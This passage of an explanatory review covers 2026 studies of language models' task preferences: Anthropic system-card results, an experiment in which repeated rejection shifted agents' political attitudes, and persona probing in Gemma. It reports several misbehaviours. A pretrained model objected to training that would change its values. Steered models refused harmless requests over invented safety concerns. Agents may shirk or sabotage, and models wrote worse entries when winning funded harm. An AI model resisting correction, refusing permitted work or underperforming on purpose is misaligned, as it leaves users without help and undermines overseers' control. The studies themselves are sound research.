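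If the trend is real, more capable models have more definite preferences, but not necessarily more ambitious ones or stronger objections to being told what to do. For example, a model that always chose processing invoices over writing poetry would count as perfectly consistent.

### Difficulty, invention and autonomy

Anthropic tests which tasks its Claude models prefer and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two methods. In the first, researchers wrote groups of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each one over a fixed set of other tasks. In the second, they ran a 50-round tournament among 3,640 realistic tasks and calculated an Elo score for each.

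The company used the same methods in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It ran the preference tests on Mythos 5.1. The two cards together allow a comparison of four models:

| Model | Hard or easy tasks | Inventing something new | Deciding what the result will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prefers the easiest to the hardest | Little or no preference | Little or no preference |
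| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearly prefers the hardest to the easiest | Strong preference | Strong preference |
| Claude Opus 5 | No clear preference between the two | Strong preference | Strong preference |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slightly prefers harder tasks | Strong preference | Strong preference |

The results don't show that more capable models consistently prefer harder tasks. All the models that Anthropic compared in the Opus 5 card tended to like tasks of medium difficulty best, but they differed in whether they preferred the hardest tasks to the easiest. Mythos 5.1 disliked the hardest tasks more than its predecessor did. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed the strongest link between preference and difficulty of any model Anthropic had tested by then, according to *Task Preferences*, a summary of those results. The model was also the first to show a statistically significant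 preference for autonomy.

Anthropic distinguishes outcome agency, the freedom to decide what the finished work will be, from method agency, the freedom to decide how to do it. Mythos 5.1 strongly preferred tasks with outcome agency and slightly preferred tasks with method agency. The invoice job offers very little outcome agency because each invoice has one correct folder.

Anthropic's discussion of these results doesn't include a separate measure of repetitive work. The closest is generativity, which means inventing something instead of reproducing existing knowledge. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 preferred more inventive tasks, right up to the top of the scale. But a task can be both inventive and repetitive, like writing 160 metaphors in a row, or neither, like summarizing Roman history.

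Opus 5 also liked tight constraints. Its favourites included designing a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself and writing a history of physics in which Newton's *Principia* never existed. Several models gave high scores to difficult mathematics, where mistakes are easy to make and often possible to check. So fear of error can't be the main influence on all their choices, though it could still make them wary of a long list of conversions with nothing else to attract them.

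Given a free choice, the recent Claude models would probably choose many other tasks over invoices. But the two cards' summaries of each model's 20 lowest-ranked tasks list sabotage, harassment, covert surveillance and propaganda, and don't mention drudgery. These models apparently distinguish work they find objectionable from work they would just rather not do, which seems to include dull office tasks.

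### Signs of discontent at work

To measure how much a model would give up to change its situation, which preferences between tasks don't show, Anthropic asked models to choose between improving their own circumstances, such as being able to end a conversation, and becoming more helpful to users. Opus 5 chose to improve its own circumstances in 41% of these trades. Anthropic reports 25% for Mythos 5.1, or 13% after leaving out replies in which the model argued that the change would also benefit users.

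The changes that Mythos 5.1 chose most often would give it information or a say in decisions. Examples include learning about its harmful mistakes and being consulted about versions of itself without safeguards. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost always refused any such change if it meant more than a brief annoyance to a person.

Anthropic also looked for discontent in ordinary use. An automated tool graded the emotional tone of Mythos 5.1 in about 20,000 conversations on the company's chat service and about as many sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool. On the chat service, the model's tone was neutral in 74.5% of conversations, positive in 24% and negative in 1.5%. About 90% of the negative conversations were due to failed tasks, and the rest to abusive or distressed users. In Claude Code, the tone was negative in 0.7% of sessions, all because of failed tasks.

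Tedium doesn't appear among these causes or in Anthropic's account of training, where the model expressed distress mostly over tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. If models disliked drudgery and showed it the way they show frustration with failure, some sign of it should have turned up in so many conversations. But developers train these models to be pleasant, so they could be bored without mentioning it. Long sessions of purely repetitive work may also have been rare in the sample.

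In three long interviews, Mythos 5.1 spoke positively of the work it does for users and rated its situation 5 out of 7. Opus 5 said it liked the content and variety of its work. Both models warned that training might have shaped such answers. In shorter, automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 raised this possibility in about 94% of its responses.

Anthropic also interviewed Opus 5 as it was after pretraining. This version gave more varied and sometimes incoherent answers, and often objected to training that would change its values. The questions were about its circumstances, so they don't show which tasks it would have chosen. Offering the same model short and long lists of conversions, before and after its training as an assistant, would show when an aversion to the longer list first appears.

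## Whether role and working conditions change what models want

An agent that has no objection to a job when it starts might still come to resent it. People's feelings about work depend partly on how their employers treat them, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about bad employers. A model given a bad job could become discontented if it responded as those writers did.

### Five or six rejections

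Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, gave models a job and then surveyed their political attitudes. They told each model that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions:

- Work: for half of the workers, the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate summaries five or six times, and the manager told them only that the work still didn't fully meet the rubric.
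- Pay: after the task, the workers learned how the team's credits had been divided. The shares were equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or tilted towards a system that a human operated.
- Manager: half had a respectful manager and half had a curt one.
- Threat: half heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced", and half heard nothing about consequences.

This makes 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, each worker rated its agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, inequality, redistribution, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

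Workers whose summaries the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system. The statement that showed the largest effect was "Society needs radical restructuring". The average shifts were small, about 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points if we take the scale to be six points long. The largest effect in standardised terms was in Sonnet, with d = −0.6, where

d = (average after repeated rejection − average after quick acceptance) / standard deviation

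The standard deviation measures how much the answers vary from session to session. If Sonnet's average fell by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 would imply a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a small shift would stand out because the answers otherwise varied so little. If the scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen Sonnet worker from the rejected group would show less faith in the system than one from the other group.

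Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models didn't change in these ways. Pay and the manager's treatment of the workers made no big difference, which surprised the researchers. The design may partly explain the result for pay, because the workers learned about pay only after the task, while the rejections took up much of the session.

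### Rejection and repetition

Imas and colleagues call the harder condition "grinding" work, but it consisted mostly of arbitrary rejection. Workers in that condition repeated a task, failed at it, got no explanation and had a longer conversation, and any of these could have changed their answers. The invoice system's job is also repetitive, but it could sort 4,000 invoices and have every one accepted.

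To separate these causes, researchers could add two more groups. One would summarise six different documents and have each summary accepted immediately. The other would have one summary rejected five times, each time with a specific and accurate reason. If only unexplained rejection changed the survey answers, researchers would learn little about the effect of dull work. That result would fit Anthropic's observation that its models' negative moments in ordinary use came mostly from failed tasks.

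The survey also measured opinions about society, which are different from wanting to stop summarising documents. The experiment didn't offer the agents another job or a way to quit. Imas and colleagues suggest that agents with these attitudes might shirk or sabotage their work, and they plan to study this.

### Notes to a future worker

Imas and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether notes could carry the effects of a bad job into later sessions. They asked each worker to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself in a different setting. New workers then received these notes and did the easier version of the job, in which the manager accepted their work quickly. On average, those with notes from workers whose work had been rejected still expressed more critical attitudes.

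The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told the future worker to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and recommended looking for some way to appeal. If there was none, the worker should "simply execute the task as given". So even a model that expresses resentment may accept its assignments.

Imas and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the notes matter in practice. A firm that started a new invoice agent every morning might assume the agent had no history, even though it read notes about the previous day's rejections before opening the first invoice. The firm could prevent this by checking the notes, but heavy editing might also remove useful advice about difficult suppliers.

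### Playing a mistreated worker

Imas and colleagues suggest that the models take on personas associated with people who do this kind of work, in line with the theory that training selects a character from those in human writing. They don't claim that the models are conscious or that their attitudes are genuine. The version of the post on Imas's own newsletter, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, puts the models' "preferences" in quotation marks. One reader of that version argued that it was a mistake to call this a drift in preferences, because the models had recognised the pattern of a frustrated worker under a bad manager and completed it.

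The role-play explanation fits the experiment's design well. Each model was given a job title, colleagues, a manager and a wage, then asked about trade unions, so a model that was just continuing the story would have had plenty of clues to follow. Some of the models' writing also showed that they recognized the setup as a study. An agent that sorts invoices without being called a worker might show a smaller effect, or none.

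Even so, a role can affect what an agent does. Marks and colleagues warned that a resentful Assistant could sabotage its developer's work.

### One model, several sets of preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested how far a role can change a model's choice of work. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and gave it short descriptions of six characters. For each character, and for the default Assistant with no description, they had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They then calculated a score for every task. Four of the characters show how much the preferences varied:

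| Character | Description | A task it liked | A task it disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aura | Has an inner life and feels diminished by rote work | Discussing whether stagnation can be good | Making a table of five AI companies |
| Mathematician | Loves proofs and has no patience for creative writing | A programming problem about number theory | Writing a scene for a romantic comedy |
| Slacker | Avoids effort | Saying whether it is true that sharks are mammals | Explaining how to exploit stolen data |
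| Contrarian | Wants the task nobody else would choose | Working out what happens near a cube spinning at 8 billion revolutions a minute | Giving three tips for staying organised |

The correlations between different characters' scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.51, so one character's preferences were at best a moderate guide to another's. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" changed very little, with a correlation of 0.975 between the scores with and without it. This suggests that the Assistant is the model's usual character even when nobody describes it.

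Aura resembles the discontented AI that people predict. It wants to think about its own nature and feels that being given dull work means being treated as a tool. But Gemma was no more intelligent as Aura than as the Assistant, because it was the same network with a paragraph added to its instructions. Gemma unsurprisingly avoided rote formatting when told to dislike it, but the result still counts against the view that a system's intelligence determines which work it prefers.

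### Looking for preferences underneath

A character's preferences could be a mask over the model's own. To investigate this, Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of preference in the model's internal activity. They fitted a formula, called a linear probe, to the Assistant's choices:

predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity after it reads a task, w contains a weight for each number, and b is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the Assistant's actual scores.

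They then applied the same formula to the other characters. The hardest test was an evil character who wanted to cause suffering. Its scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a formula that detected only what the Assistant would like should have predicted them badly. Instead, the predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil character's scores, though this accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest. The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery behind their preferences, even when those preferences differ.

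Gilg and colleagues could also change Gemma's choices by adding w to its internal activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. This could move the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. In open-ended conversation, pushing the activity far enough one way made the model refuse harmless requests because of invented safety concerns, and pushing it far enough the other way made it turn down work as beneath it. In the second case, Gemma became disdainful of its work, as in the popular prediction about intelligent machines, but the researchers had not made it any more capable.

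Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single set of preferences that influenced every character, as one would expect if one hidden agent were playing them all. They found no clear sign of one. After they controlled for the character a probe was trained on and the character it was predicting, the remaining part of the predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences about as much as those of several other characters, and slightly less than the mathematician's.

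These results may not hold for every model. The probe also worked on a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, but changing that model's internal activity didn't control its choices in the same way. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the Assistant's probe barely correlated with the sadist's scores (−0.10). But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model carried over to all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. A prompt may change which preferences a model expresses, while training can sometimes give it new preferences that work differently inside the model.

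### What a model has read about its users

*Social Priors*, from October 2026, keeps the model's role the same and changes what it has read about the people it works for. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen3-32B, each on a different set of about 12,000 synthetic documents. All four sets described the same uses of AI, such as reviewing scientific papers, but gave the users different motives. Most users wanted to help others in the first set, exploit others in the second, pursue legitimate goals of their own in the third, and simply get the task done in the fourth.

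The researchers then gave the models the earlier choices between creative and tedious tasks, but varied who would benefit. They described each task as something a user needed, a third party would use, the model would do for its own interest, or nobody would read. Another version left the model free to choose. Each model made 2,272 comparisons, and the calculation accounted for how tedious the tasks were.

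The original model strongly preferred to help the user. Its score for helping the user was 1.57 higher than for helping a third party, and 2.94 higher than for work nobody would read. The function σ from the tedium experiment converts these differences into probabilities. If two tasks were otherwise equally attractive, the original model would choose helping the user over helping a third party about 83% of the time, and over work nobody would read about 95% of the time. For the model that had read about exploitative users, the differences were 0.15 and 1.40, which correspond to 54% and 80%.

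A model that sorts invoices to help someone could therefore have less reason to do so if it came to think badly of the people who use AI. But all four kinds of training lowered the score for every beneficiary, so some of the change came from the training itself rather than its message. The pattern was also less clear in a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Because the published scores compare beneficiaries, they don't show whether the documents made the model more averse to tedium.

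The model trained on exploitative users also attributed bad intentions to ordinary ones, in 78% of harmless requests compared with at most 2% for the other models. When it could help fully, help partly, ask a question or refuse, it scored 0.79 for helpfulness on harmless requests, where 1 means full help every time. The original model scored 0.87. This difference is much smaller than the difference in attributed intentions, so even a model that attributes bad intentions to its users may still help most of them.

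The change doesn't seem to be only a shift away from the usual Assistant character. All four copies had moved away from that character in their internal activity, and the one that read about exploitation had moved furthest. When *Social Priors* limited this movement, the models kept their beliefs about users and sent almost the same amounts of money in a trust game. However, the paper didn't run this test on the choice between tasks.

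### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A model's preference for one task or outcome doesn't necessarily affect how well it works. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) treats a link between preferences and behaviour as a precondition for one kind of misalignment, because a model can't pursue a bad goal if its preferences don't influence what it does. In the paper's experiments, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

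Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested performance more directly by offering models something they preferred in return for good work. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. Other outcomes concerned religious groups and government policies. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices on average.

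Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. In one version, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking if its entry won, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had offered. The tasks were the essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations mentioned earlier.

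If the preferred outcomes had no effect, the judges would favour those entries half the time. They favoured them 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. There was no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks to check whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges favoured the changed version |
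|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong instruction to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The other three changes show that the models could do better or worse and that the judges could tell. The strong instruction reliably improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations. The role also mattered, since a single word about the writer's ability had more effect than the chance to save lives. The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. This was clearest in grant abstracts, where judges preferred the entry written under that condition only 29.9% of the time. That comparison excluded open refusals.

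The incentives may have been too weak, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that larger ones worked better. The gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't predict the quality of its work. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either. A forum discussion of the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, raised the question of whether the setup was realistic, since writing tasks don't usually involve a sponsor who saves lives in return for a good essay. Making the stakes more prominent might have fixed this, but it could also have led the models to guess what the experimenters wanted to see.

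These results weaken the case for one version of Mallen's proposal to reward models for cooperating, the one he tried when he offered Claude a charity donation. A model might consistently choose a donation without working any harder to earn it. Zhou and Ackerman didn't offer rewards such as a guaranteed high score, so their results are weaker evidence about those. They also measured preferences about the state of the world, not about the work itself, so a model that prefers poetry to invoices could still do the invoices badly.

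### Effort on longer tasks

Some other studies do connect what models prefer with how they perform tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and they put more effort into those tasks and did them better. But a model might report more motivation for tasks it is already good at, in which case motivation wouldn't explain the better performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

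In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), older Claude models could choose between letters on different themes. One model sometimes passed up the option that would have made it more productive. When the choices carried costs and rewards, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a favoured theme about 25% of the time, although it wasn't clear how much those costs and rewards mattered to them.

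*Value Leakage* (2026) tested models on a longer task in which they had to keep trying to send a donation. How long they persisted depended on who would receive it. The researchers stopped each run after 300 turns to save money. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this limit in 106 of 850 runs, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent, so the true differences in persistence may be larger than measured.

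This can be consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's result. A model that writes an essay in a single reply never has to decide whether to continue, but an agent faces that decision after every failed attempt. An invoice agent might sort every supplier's bills with equal accuracy but give up sooner on a failed payment to a supplier it cared less about. A firm that checked only sorting accuracy would miss the difference.
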